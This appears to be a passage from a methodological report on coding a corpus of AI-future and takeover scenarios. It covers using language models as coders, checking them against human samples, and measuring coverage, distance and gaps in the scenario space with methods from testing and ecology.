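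The evidence on stories is less encouraging. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) compares automated codes for 200 stories with codes that the author had reviewed. Exact agreement was highest, at 85.5%, on whether the narration is mainly in the first, second or third person. It was lowest, at 2.5%, on the types of relationship in the story, partly because coders could choose several types and had to match on all of them. Agreement averaged 69% on yes-or-no features and 37% on ordered scales. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that correlations between model and human codes for narratives are typically low to moderate.

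Quotations make such disagreements easier to settle. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found that agreement was too low for both people and models. The researchers struggled to judge the labels because they did not know which words the coders had focused on. A model can quote a passage for every code. A simple program can then check that the passage appears in the scenario, but only a person can check that it supports the code.

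### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Even a fairly accurate model can lead to a wrong conclusion if its errors are more common in one group of texts than in another. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published studies with 18 models and several prompts, then used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each result with the one based on human codes.

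The best models Baumann and colleagues tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. The models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models coding ideology or the framing of an issue. It was unrelated to how well human coders agreed with one another, so a high kappa between two people does not show that a model's codes are safe to use. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but high accuracy did not remove the risk in their tests.

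Prompt wording made little difference on average, accounting for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. But a researcher who wanted a particular answer could pick among the models and a few paraphrased prompts to produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect. The term "LLM hacking" covers both this deliberate selection and honest mistakes.

A scenario team would face the same problem if it asked whether think tanks describe fast takeoffs more often than governments do. It could try three models and four prompts and, without meaning to mislead anyone, keep the combination that produces the most sensible-looking map, which might be the one that best matches the team's expectations. The team should therefore use a training set to choose the model and prompt before it sees any results for the whole corpus.

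### Coding the reputation instead of the text

Language models' training data probably includes the best-known AI scenarios and much of the commentary on them. *AI 2027* is famous as a story of rapid AI takeover, so a model might code the slowdown ending as "misaligned" even though the leading AI in that ending is aligned. It might also take a date from an article about the authors' later forecasts instead of from the scenario.

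*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reports a similar effect for 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Four models classified each statement as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear, first without a party name and then with the name of each of four parties. Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 14 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17 points more likely. The models also responded to the names of centrist parties, whereas people in an earlier experiment had responded only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be smaller in newer ones.

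A model may be able to code a famous text largely from memory. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had two models summarise the plots of 25 literary classics, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from memory. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. Summaries based on the full text usually won, but for *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a few others, summaries from memory sometimes did better. This is partly because the models read some books poorly, and some of their summaries based on the full text of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete. Still, it would be hard to tell from a plausible answer whether a model had used the text.

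*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) describes research on company earnings calls in which telling a model to ignore what it knew did not completely remove the influence of later events.

To check whether the model recognises a scenario, a team can first show it passages without the title and ask where they come from. In *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a small model named the correct author for 33% of literary excerpts. But recognising a scenario does not prove that the model codes it from memory, so the team also needs to alter the text and see how the codes change.

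*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) offers a template for testing whether models rely on having seen a text before. The researchers replaced the case names and citations in legal texts with artificial ones, and the models' answers stayed the same 88% of the time. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that still recognised a text would also have given the same answer. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) points out that a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without naming them. In the same way, a scenario in which a company's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using a suspect AI is recognisable even if the company is renamed.

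The stronger test is to change details in a scenario that should change a code. The table shows how this could work for the race ending of *AI 2027*.

| Change to the text | Correct result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| New title and new names for companies, people and AI systems | all codes stay the same | codes change |
| Every date moved ten years later | timeline becomes "2035 or later" | timeline stays "before 2035" |
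| Officials on the committee gain a veto over the leading project | governance becomes "strong" | governance stays "weak" |
| The final AI pursues goals its directors endorse | alignment becomes "aligned" | alignment stays "misaligned" |

The editor has to carry each change through the whole story, because a leftover date or sentence could justify the old code.

A changed code in the first row does not by itself prove that the model had relied on the story's reputation, because removing names also removes information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Anonymization and Information Loss* that models predicted credit downgrades better from original financial texts than from anonymised ones, and that knowledge of later events did not explain the difference. The loss also varies by task. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, of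 two tests with long inputs and many names, performance dropped substantially on one and hardly at all on the other.

Making the same kinds of changes to little-known scenarios helps separate the two explanations. Suppose new names change 10% of the codes for little-known scenarios and 25% for famous ones. The loss of information would probably affect both groups, so the extra 15 percentage points suggest that the model had been using what it already knew about the famous ones.

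### Filling in what the text leaves out

When a scenario doesn't specify a variable, a model may fill it in with whatever similar stories usually contain. Human coders who have read many takeover stories may do the same. Nobody seems to have directly tested how often models do this when coding scenarios, but two studies suggest that the risk is real.

In the experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, naming the Greens as the source made language models 38 points less likely to choose "neutral or unclear" over a definite code. The drop for human coders was 19 points. The comparison uses the model analysis that most closely matches the one for human coders.

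In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), three language models coded 5,846 explanations of judgements about literary style. They recorded which criteria each explanation used, such as clarity or novelty, and whether each criterion counted for or against the text. Kappa was between 0.40 and 0.70 for whether a criterion was present, and between 0.88 and 0.96 for whether it counted for or against the text. If the same pattern holds for scenarios, models will be less reliable at coding whether a text addresses alignment than at coding which outcome it describes.

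Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing every unclear text into a fixed category may raise agreement while making the codes less valid. They suggest reporting a range instead, found by counting all unclear texts first as "no" and then as "yes".

To measure how often a model infers a code when it should enter "silent", a team can delete the passage that settles a variable and have the model code the remaining text. In *Handover*, the invented story of a gradual transition, the only statement about alignment is that the systems "broadly do what people want". Without those words, the correct code is "silent", and a model that still enters "aligned" has inferred it from the calm tone or the treaty. Ten or twenty such deletions, spread over all the variables, would give a rough rate for this error.

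### When several models share an error

Using several models helps catch mistakes only if the models make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even if they came from different companies.

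The same pattern appears in forecasting, which is closer to coding a story about the future. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies answered 568 questions about events with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell together perfectly.

Shared errors can make the codes look better. Suppose two models each code polarity correctly for 90% of 200 scenarios.

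| | Independent errors | Half of each model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 162 | 170 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| They disagree | 36 | 20 |
| Agreement | 82% | 90% |

Agreement rises from 82% to 90%, while the number of errors that a comparison of the models cannot detect rises from 2 to 10.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree too much depends on how often one expects independent models to agree. Some questions are difficult for everyone, so even models with nothing in common would often fail on the same ones. This matters for explaining why models agree, but a coding team won't notice a shared error, whatever its cause.

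Disagreement between models is more informative. Nakamura and colleagues found that two randomly chosen models disagreed on about 8% of the texts on which all three people agreed, and on about 25% of those on which the people were split. A team can therefore have a person check every scenario on which models disagree. It still has to check some of the others, because agreement among models does not mean that they judged independently, as *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) also notes.

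Running one model many times helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that ten forecasting agents using the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In the experiment with Austrian manifestos, most models were highly consistent over ten runs, with an alpha above 0.8, but no model's alpha with human coders exceeded 0.56. Repeated runs measure whether a model's codes are stable, but they can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

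### A model that argues and people who decide

A model can also write the arguments while people make the decisions. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) did this in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* when they built scenarios of human technology 1,000 years from now. They hoped the scenarios would help astronomers decide what signs of alien technology to look for. Their method, morphological analysis, required them to judge which pairs of values could occur together.

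The team had Anthropic's model Claude write short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair. The researchers reviewed these, corrected mistakes and scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They used one grid for the economy, politics and society and another for technology.

| Grid | Combinations | Pairs of values | Score needed to keep a pair | Pairs struck out | Combinations left |
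|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, politics and society | 16 | 20 | 2 or 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Technology | 360 | 113 | 3 | 50 | 11 |

The team chose a stricter rule for technology, so it dropped pairs with "moderate" consistency from the technology grid but kept them in the other. The team then combined the results of the two grids and merged similar scenarios to get its final ten.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues report that Claude saved them significant time but made some erroneous assessments. They don't report how many they corrected, so the study illustrates how to divide the work but isn't evidence of the model's accuracy. The human scores were not independent of Claude's assessments, because the researchers had read its arguments first. Haman cites an experiment in which a model's suggestions changed the labels people gave in subjective tasks.

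In scenario coding, this arrangement would suit disputes that people have failed to settle. If two coders disagree about polarity in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a model can collect the passages that support "unipolar" and those that support "multipolar", and a third person can decide. It is less suitable for the first round of coding, where people's judgements should be used to check the model's.

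### Correcting averages with a human sample

If people code a random sample of the scenarios, the team can estimate how far the model's totals are off and correct them. Suppose a model codes 30% of 200 scenarios as multipolar. People then code a random 50 of the 200 and find that 44% are multipolar, while the model's figure for the same 50 is 32%. In the sample, the model's share is 12 points too low, so the team adds 12 points to its share for the whole corpus:

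30% + (44% − 32%) = 42%

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It makes no assumption about how accurate the model is. But if the model is good, the estimate is more precise than one from the human sample alone. How much more precise depends on how often the model and the people disagree about individual scenarios. The 50 scenarios might divide like this:

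| | Model: multipolar | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: multipolar | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| People: other | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Total | 16 | 34 | 50 |

With these figures, the corrected share of 42% has a margin of error of about 9 points, while the human sample's 44% has a margin of about 12. If the totals were the same but people and the model disagreed on 22 scenarios instead of 8, the corrected margin would be about 16 points, and the team would do better to use the human sample alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the model's codes an adjustable weight. With the right weight, the result is never less precise than the human sample alone.

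*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to comparisons, such as whether government scenarios are more often multipolar than others. Its method, design-based supervised learning, first learns to predict the human codes from the model's codes and other facts about each text, then uses the human sample to correct the predictions. The researchers tested it on 18 datasets. In one, a model correctly judged whether a text contained misinformation 78% of the time, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was 9 percentage points off. With 100 human labels, the method removed almost all of this bias.

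Both methods require a sample in which every scenario has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The team therefore can't just pick the 50 that look interesting. It can sample difficult scenarios more heavily if it sets the chances in advance and adjusts for them.

Small samples also limit what the correction can do. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found a trade-off between removing bias and keeping estimates precise. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false positives to normal levels but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. They also found that 100 human labels alone often protected better against false positives than a much larger set of model labels. A team with 200 scenarios should therefore consider having people code all of them.

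The human codes may be wrong too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) introduces a correction for studies in which an expert reviews only some of the human codes. In the paper's tests, the correction reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's codes alone. It is meant for large datasets, and the paper's simulations had 50,000 items. With only 50 scenarios, having a third person settle every disagreement is simpler.

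### Why a rare cell needs a human reader

The correction fixes averages, but finding a gap depends on coding each scenario correctly. Egami and colleagues say their method does not suit studies that need a correct code for each document.

Suppose the model puts one of the 200 scenarios in the cell for a fast, multipolar takeoff before 2035 with aligned AI and strong governance. A random sample of 50 has a 25% chance of including that scenario. If the sample includes it and people decide it belongs elsewhere, the corrected share for the cell is 0.5% + (0% − 2%) = −1.5%, which is impossible. The calculation isn't meant to determine whether the cell is occupied, so somebody has to read the scenario to find out.

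People should therefore read every scenario that is alone in its cell, however accurate the model is overall. The opposite error, in which a cell looks empty because the model misplaced the only scenario that belongs there, is harder to find. A model or human coder with 90% accuracy on each of the five variables could still misplace about four scenarios in ten. Before reporting a gap, people should read the scenarios that differ from the empty cell on just one variable, starting with those on which models or repeated runs disagreed. Because people choose these scenarios deliberately, they must not add the results to the random sample used to correct the averages.

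### A protocol for coding with a model

1. Fix the model version and record its settings and the dates of use. Companies often update or withdraw commercial models. A team can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, and Nakamura and colleagues found that these performed about as well as commercial ones.
2. Put the full codebook in the prompt, test it on a training set, and make no further changes once coding starts.
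3. Code each scenario in a fresh session, so that earlier stories cannot influence the answer. Require a quotation for every code and have a program check it against the text. If the quotation is missing or invented, send the code to a person.
4. Run the whole corpus at least three times, and once more with a model from another company. Send every disagreement to a person, and don't count repeated runs as extra coders.
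5. Test for reputation and silence with altered copies of both famous and obscure scenarios. If the model fails on a variable, have people code that variable throughout.
6. Draw a random human sample. The coders work without seeing the model's codes, and a third person settles their disagreements. Report agreement between the people and the model for each variable and each value.
7. Report the model's original shares next to the corrected ones, with margins of error.
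8. Have a person read every lone occupant of a cell and the nearest neighbours of every reported gap.
9. Publish the prompts, the model's full answers and the human codes, and list every model and prompt the team tried, including those it rejected.

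## Measuring coverage and distance

Once every scenario has a profile, the team has to work out from the table of codes what is missing. The result depends heavily on the measure they choose. The eight coded takeover stories from the 2021 comparison fill 75% of the possible cells and contain 100% of the possible pairs of values, but a formula that ecologists also call "coverage" gives 37.5%. All three figures are correct because they measure different things.

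### Occupied cells

The takeover table's three two-valued variables (speed, polarity and type of misalignment) form eight cells. If *Soft takeoff*, with its entry "outer or inner", counts as outer, the stories fall like this:

| | Outer | Inner |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, unipolar | 1 | 1 |
| Fast, multipolar | 1 | 0 |
| Slow, unipolar | 1 | 0 |
| Slow, multipolar | 3 | 1 |

The stories occupy six of the eight cells, so cell coverage is 75%. If *Soft takeoff* counts as both outer and inner misalignment, coverage rises to seven of eight, or 88%, and only the fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned cell stays empty.

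Such a figure is easier to judge when compared with what chance would produce. If eight stories landed at random in eight equally likely cells, they would fill 8 × (1 − (7/8)⁸) = 5.3 cells on average and leave 2.7 empty. The takeover stories leave two empty, so chance alone could explain these gaps, without any neglect. Lauer's environmental map also has an empty octant, but with 341 scenarios in eight octants, chance would almost never leave one empty, so that gap needs another explanation.

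Cell coverage also hides concentration, such as the three takeover stories that share one cell. A simple measure that takes it into account is the effective number of cells, one of the "Hill numbers" that ecologists use to describe diversity. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give the general formula. In the version used here, the analyst squares each cell's share of the stories, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the total:

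1 / (5 × (1/8)² + (3/8)²) = 4.6

The stories are therefore about as varied as if they were spread evenly over 4.6 cells, which is not much below the six they occupy. If eight stories were placed at random, three or more would fall in the same cell about half the time. For Lauer's map, the effective number is only 1.3, although seven octants are occupied.

### When the grid outgrows the corpus

A corpus of 60 scenarios can fill at most 60 of the 512 cells formed by CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters, or 12%. If the scenarios were placed at random, they would fill about 57 cells, or 11%. The share of cells filled is therefore almost the same for a perfectly spaced corpus and a random one, and mainly reflects the number of scenarios.

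The grid by Kilian and colleagues has about 15 million cells, so the same 60 scenarios could fill at most 0.0004% of it. Doubling the corpus would raise this to 0.0008%. Nearly every cell would be empty no matter what the scenarios described, so a list of empty cells would be useless. An analyst can still learn from a grid this large by looking at a few variables at a time.

### Pairs of values

Software testers have the same problem. A program with many settings has too many combinations to test, so testers try to include every combination of values for any two or three settings at least once. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) define the matching measure as the number of different value combinations of a given size that appear in a set, divided by the number that could appear. For combinations of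 two values, this measure is called pair coverage.

The takeover table has three pairs of variables with four pairs of values each, or 12 pairs of values in total. All 12 appear, even though only six of the eight cells are occupied. Four stories would be enough to cover them, namely *Flash economy*, *Soft takeoff*, *What failure looks like, part 2* and the inner version of *Brain in a box*, so pair coverage could be 100% with half of the cells empty. Writing a story for either empty cell would fill that cell but add no new pair.

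With more variables, the profiles needed are an even smaller share of the grid. The table shows six profiles on nine yes-or-no variables, A to I, where 1 means yes. Together they contain all 144 possible pairs of values.

| Profile | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
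| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Profile 1 has "no" for every variable, so it covers the "no"/"no" combination for every pair. Each variable is "yes" in three of the other five profiles, and no two variables have the same three. Any two sets of three profiles out of five overlap, so both variables in a pair are "yes" in at least one profile. Because the two sets differ, each variable is also "yes" in at least one profile where the other is "no".

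Six profiles are enough for up to ten variables, because five profiles remain after the first and there are ten ways to choose three of them. With only five profiles, four remain after the first, and there are four ways to choose three of them, so the same method handles only four variables. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) reports a theorem that no other arrangement covers more variables with the same number of profiles, so five profiles cannot cover all the pairs of nine variables. The free mathematics program Sage can build these sets of profiles, as *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) explains.

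The six profiles fill only 1.2% of the 512 cells. The table by Lawrence and colleagues also gives the minimum for larger combinations:

| Every combination of | Profiles needed for nine yes-or-no variables |
|---|---|
| two values | 6 |
| three values | 12 |
| four values | 24 |
| all nine values | 512 |

A corpus of 60 scenarios could therefore include every combination of four values, but only if somebody had planned it that way. Real scenarios cluster, so missing pairs are a sign that authors tend to link certain values. Kilian's grid has 981 pairs of values from different variables, and each scenario contains 91 of them, so 60 scenarios could also cover every pair there, even though they fill almost none of the cells.

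Software testers have evidence that small combinations of values matter most. Qin and colleagues cite studies of fault reports in which testing every pair would have found over 70% of faults, and testing every triple about 90%. In their own experiments on eight open-source projects, coverage of value combinations was a valid predictor of how many faults a set of tests would find.

Nobody has shown the same for scenarios. Unlike a program failure, the importance of a future is a matter of judgement, and it can easily depend on three values at once. A treaty in force during *Sprint*, for instance, combines a fast takeoff, a misaligned AI and strong governance. Other stories could cover each pair of these values even if none covered all three together. A team that reports pair coverage should therefore also report triple coverage when the corpus is large enough.

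A coverage report should also give the number of times each pair occurs. Six of the 12 pairs in the takeover table appear in only one story. Without the inner version of *Brain in a box*, two pairs would disappear and coverage would fall to 83%. The eight stories contain 24 pairs in total, and half of those are repeats. Carlsen and colleagues, who assessed six global environmental sets, describe a trade-off between covering the space of possible scenarios and adding redundancy. A repeat wastes space when somebody is designing a set of five scenarios, but in a corpus it is useful evidence that more than one author has considered a combination.

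A team can also use pairs to compare two groups of scenarios. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines *set-difference coverage* as the share of one group's combinations that the other group lacks. In the takeover table, the fast stories contain three of the four combinations of polarity and misalignment. One of these, unipolar with inner misalignment, does not occur in the slow stories, so the difference is 1/3. A team could compare government scenarios with those from online forums in the same way. It should calculate the figure in both directions, because one group may contain all of the other's combinations and many more.

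### Distance between profiles

The simplest distance between two profiles is the Hamming distance, which is the number of variables on which they differ. Many authors divide it by the number of variables, so it runs from 0 to 1. *Sprint* and *Handover* differ on all five of their variables, so their distance is 5, or 1 after division. *Flash economy* and *Production web* differ on only one of their three variables, speed, so their distance is 1, or 1/3 after division.

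The average distance between two takeover stories is 1.5, close to the 1.71 it would be if each of the eight cells held one story. But the average can be high even when most cells are empty. If four stories were fast, unipolar and outer-misaligned, and the other four were slow, multipolar and inner-misaligned, the average distance would also be 1.71, although six of the eight cells would be empty.

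The average distance from each story to its *nearest* neighbour shows the difference. It is 0 for the corpus with two cells, 1 for the one that fills all eight, and 0.63 for the actual stories. Qin and colleagues call this average "diversity" and the average over all pairs "similarity", even though a higher "similarity" means the profiles are less alike.

Futures researchers have used similar measures to choose small sets of scenarios. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) notes that most authors want the scenarios in a set to be internally consistent and different enough to span a diverse range of futures. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg) expresses the second requirement mathematically, looking for the set whose members differ most from one another. *Choosing diverse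 sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) looks for sets that remain diverse when people disagree about how to define the variables and values. According to Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki, an earlier method by Tietje also aims for a small set that is as plausible and diverse as possible.

By these definitions, the four takeover stories that contain every pair would make an excellent set, since any two of them differ on exactly two variables. Someone looking for gaps, however, starts with existing scenarios and needs to measure how far each empty cell lies from the nearest occupied one.

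Both empty cells in the takeover table are one change away from an occupied cell. An author could reach the fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned cell from *Flash economy* by giving the AI systems goals of their own, from the inner version of *Brain in a box* by adding more AI systems, or from *What failure looks like, part 2* by making progress sudden. The other empty cell also has three occupied neighbours. With only *Sprint* and *Handover* in the corpus, 10 of the 30 empty cells are one change away from an occupied cell and 20 are two changes away.

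A short distance means that an existing story could be adapted with few changes to its codes, but the gap may still be important and the adaptation difficult. For example, putting a treaty in force during *Sprint* is one change, but it could alter everything that happens afterwards.

### How weights change the ranking of gaps

The Hamming distance treats every difference as equally large. Gower's distance, which the statistician John Gower proposed in 1971, is more flexible. *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) gives it in this form:

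distance = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each d is the difference on one variable and each w is that variable's weight. For unordered values, d is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numbers, d is the gap between the two values divided by the variable's range in the data. If no variable is numerical and all the weights are equal, the result is the Hamming distance divided by the number of variables.

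Weighting the variables can break a tie between gaps. The two empty cells in the takeover table are equally far from their nearest stories, and both have an average distance of 0.58 from all eight stories. If speed counts double, the average becomes 0.59 for the fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned cell and 0.53 for the slow, unipolar, inner-misaligned one. If polarity counts double instead, the two figures swap. A team that chose the weights after seeing the results could therefore rank either gap first.

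All the gaps are equally far from their nearest story, however the three variables are weighted, because each gap has an occupied neighbour along each variable. This makes distance to the nearest story the safer measure here.

Equal weights aren't neutral either. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues, 2024) shows that the number of values a variable can take affects how much it contributes to the total distance. If all values are equally common, two random profiles differ on a two-valued variable 50% of the time and on a five-valued variable 80% of the time, so the five-valued variable has more influence on the total.

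They solve this by dividing each variable's difference by its average across the data, so that every variable contributes equally on average. In the takeover table, 54% of story pairs differ on speed and 54% differ on polarity, but only 43% differ on misalignment, because six of the eight stories are outer-misaligned. After the correction, a difference in misalignment counts 25% more than one in speed. This makes sense if rare values should stand out, but a team may not want a value's weight to depend on how common it is.

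Numbers cause the opposite problem. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) finds that Gower's distance gives numerical variables much less weight than categories, because two different categories are always 1 apart. One extreme number makes this worse. If four scenarios place advanced AI in 2027, 2035, 2045 and 2125, the distance between the first two is 8 years divided by the 98-year range, or only 0.08. Without the 2125 scenario, it would be 0.44. Coding dates in a few broad periods avoids this.

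If either of two scenarios doesn't specify a variable, an analyst can give that variable zero weight when calculating the distance between them. A scenario coded only as "fast" would then have a distance of 0 from every other fast scenario, as if it were identical to all of them. The team should therefore report how many variables each distance is based on and set a minimum number.

**Ordered values.** Suppose the team replaces the speeds "fast" and "slow" with "sudden", "months" and "years". It codes *Brain in a box* as "sudden", *Flash economy* as "months" and the rest as "years". The grid now has 12 cells, six of them occupied. If the speeds have no order, every empty cell is one change from a story. If they are ordered, with "months" treated as halfway between the other two, moving from "sudden" to "months" counts as half a change.

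| Empty cell | Distance to nearest story, unordered | Distance to nearest story, ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, multipolar, inner | 1 | 1 |
| Years, unipolar, inner | 1 | 1 |
| Sudden, multipolar, outer | 1 | 0.5 |
| Months, unipolar, outer | 1 | 0.5 |
| Months, unipolar, inner | 1 | 0.5 |
| Months, multipolar, inner | 1 | 0.5 |

Using the order shows which cells differ from a story only by a small step in speed and which need a larger change. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) warns that treating ordered values as plain categories ignores information. But the order doesn't determine the size of each step. The gap between days and months may matter more to a government than the gap between months and years, in which case 0.5 is the wrong figure.

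**Correlated variables.** Suppose the team adds a fourth variable, warning time, which is short in every fast story and long in every slow one. A difference in speed now counts twice. The averages for the two original gaps become 0.59 and 0.53, the same as if the team had doubled the weight of speed. Cell coverage falls from 75% to 38% because the grid doubles to 16 cells.

The team could drop one of the two variables or give each half the weight. Some statistical distances adjust for correlation automatically. In van de Velden's version for numerical variables, a difference that goes against the usual correlation counts for more than one that follows it. This might appeal to someone looking for unusual futures, since a fast takeoff with a long warning would stand out. But so would combinations that are rare because they make no sense, and the analyst would still have to judge each one.

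### The largest empty region

Listing empty cells one by one is impractical on a large grid, and it hides that many may be empty for the same reason. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) offer a better way to describe them in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*. They wanted to find groups of people missing from AI training data, but their method works for any table of categories.

A pattern fixes some variables and leaves the others open. For example, "fast and multipolar, with any misalignment" contains two cells of the takeover table. A pattern is uncovered if fewer cases match it than a chosen threshold. It is *maximal* if it is uncovered but would be covered if any one of its fixed variables were left open. The maximal uncovered patterns are the broadest accurate descriptions of what is missing, and the one that contains the most cells is the largest uncovered region.

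With a threshold of one story, the takeover table has two maximal uncovered patterns. These are its two empty cells, because every pair of values occurs somewhere, so the largest empty region is a single cell. With only *Sprint* and *Handover* in the corpus, there are 20 maximal uncovered patterns, one for each missing pair of values. Each spans 8 of the 32 cells, so the lack of a story with, for example, a fast takeoff in a multipolar world leaves a quarter of the grid empty.

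The method is most useful for large grids, because a reader can understand and debate a missing pair of values but not a list of over a million empty cells. If no scenario in a corpus coded with Kilian's variables combined a fast transition with strong international governance, that one missing pair would account for 1,259,712 empty cells.

Raising the threshold shows where the corpus is thin. If a pattern needs at least three matching takeover stories to count as covered, the broadest uncovered pattern is "inner misalignment", which spans half of the grid but matches only two of the eight stories. Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30 cases per group for training data, which would be far too strict here. One scenario is enough to close a gap, so the main threshold should be one, and higher thresholds can supplement it.

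The size of a region depends on the coding scheme, just as coverage does. Splitting one open variable from two values into four would double the number of empty cells in a pattern without changing what is missing. The team should therefore report which values the pattern fixes, and how many, alongside the number of cells. Asudeh and colleagues rely on a human expert to identify patterns that are empty because they are impossible.

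### Estimating types that nobody has seen

Ecologists use formulas to estimate how many species they missed when they caught a sample of animals. If we treat scenarios as animals and cells as species, the same formulas might estimate how many kinds of scenario the search has not found. Comparing two researchers' lists instead estimates how many individual scenarios are missing.

The best-known formula comes from Alan Turing's work on German ciphers in the Second World War, which I. J. Good later published. It uses the number of species seen exactly once, because a sample with many of these probably missed others. If f₁ is the number of species seen once and n is the size of the sample, the estimated coverage is:

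1 − f₁ / n

Five cells in the takeover table hold one story each, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. Unlike in the rest of this section, coverage here means the estimated share of all stories, found or not, whose cell already appears in the sample. Chao, Chiu and colleagues explain in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity* (2017) that the remainder is also the probability that the next case will belong to a new species. The next takeover story would therefore have a 62.5% chance of falling in one of the two empty cells.

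A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of species. It rests on the idea that a species nobody has seen is probably no more common than one seen once. Dividing the estimated share of all unseen species by the average share of a species seen once gives a minimum for the number unseen. The original formula divides by the number of species seen exactly twice (f₂), which is zero here, so the analyst has to use the bias-corrected version that Schmitz and Rahmann give:

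observed species + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 6 + (5 × 4) / 2 = 16

The bias-corrected formula estimates 16 types of story, but the grid has only eight cells. The version by Chao and colleagues, which includes a small correction for sample size, gives 14.75. Counting *Soft takeoff* as both outer and inner leaves only one cell empty, but raises the bias-corrected estimate from 16 to 22. Without that change, one more story like the inner version of *Brain in a box* would lower the estimate from 16 to 9.

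The most obvious problem is that the formula has no upper limit. It is meant for forests and oceans, where nobody knows how many species exist, but the team that writes a codebook fixes the number of cells. Capping the estimate at eight doesn't help, because it amounts to predicting that writers will eventually fill every cell, including any that are impossible.

The stories also aren't random draws, since the researchers picked them to show differences and gave *Brain in a box* two rows. This deliberately produces cells with a single story, which raise the formula's estimate of how many types are missing. The estimate also rises when writers try to be original and falls when they copy one another. Coding errors can create false single-story cells too.

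Eight stories is a very small sample for these formulas. Schmitz and Rahmann tested them on simulated populations of 10,000 species, with samples of at least 1,000 individuals. The simple formulas usually gave totals that were too low in those tests, but here the totals are too high.

The results are less absurd with a larger corpus and few cells. None of Lauer's octants contains exactly one scenario, so the estimated coverage is 100% and the Chao1 estimate is seven octants, the number observed. If the scenarios were random draws, the empty octant's true share would probably be below 1%, since none of the 341 fell there. This suggests that such scenarios are rare, but it doesn't show that none exist.

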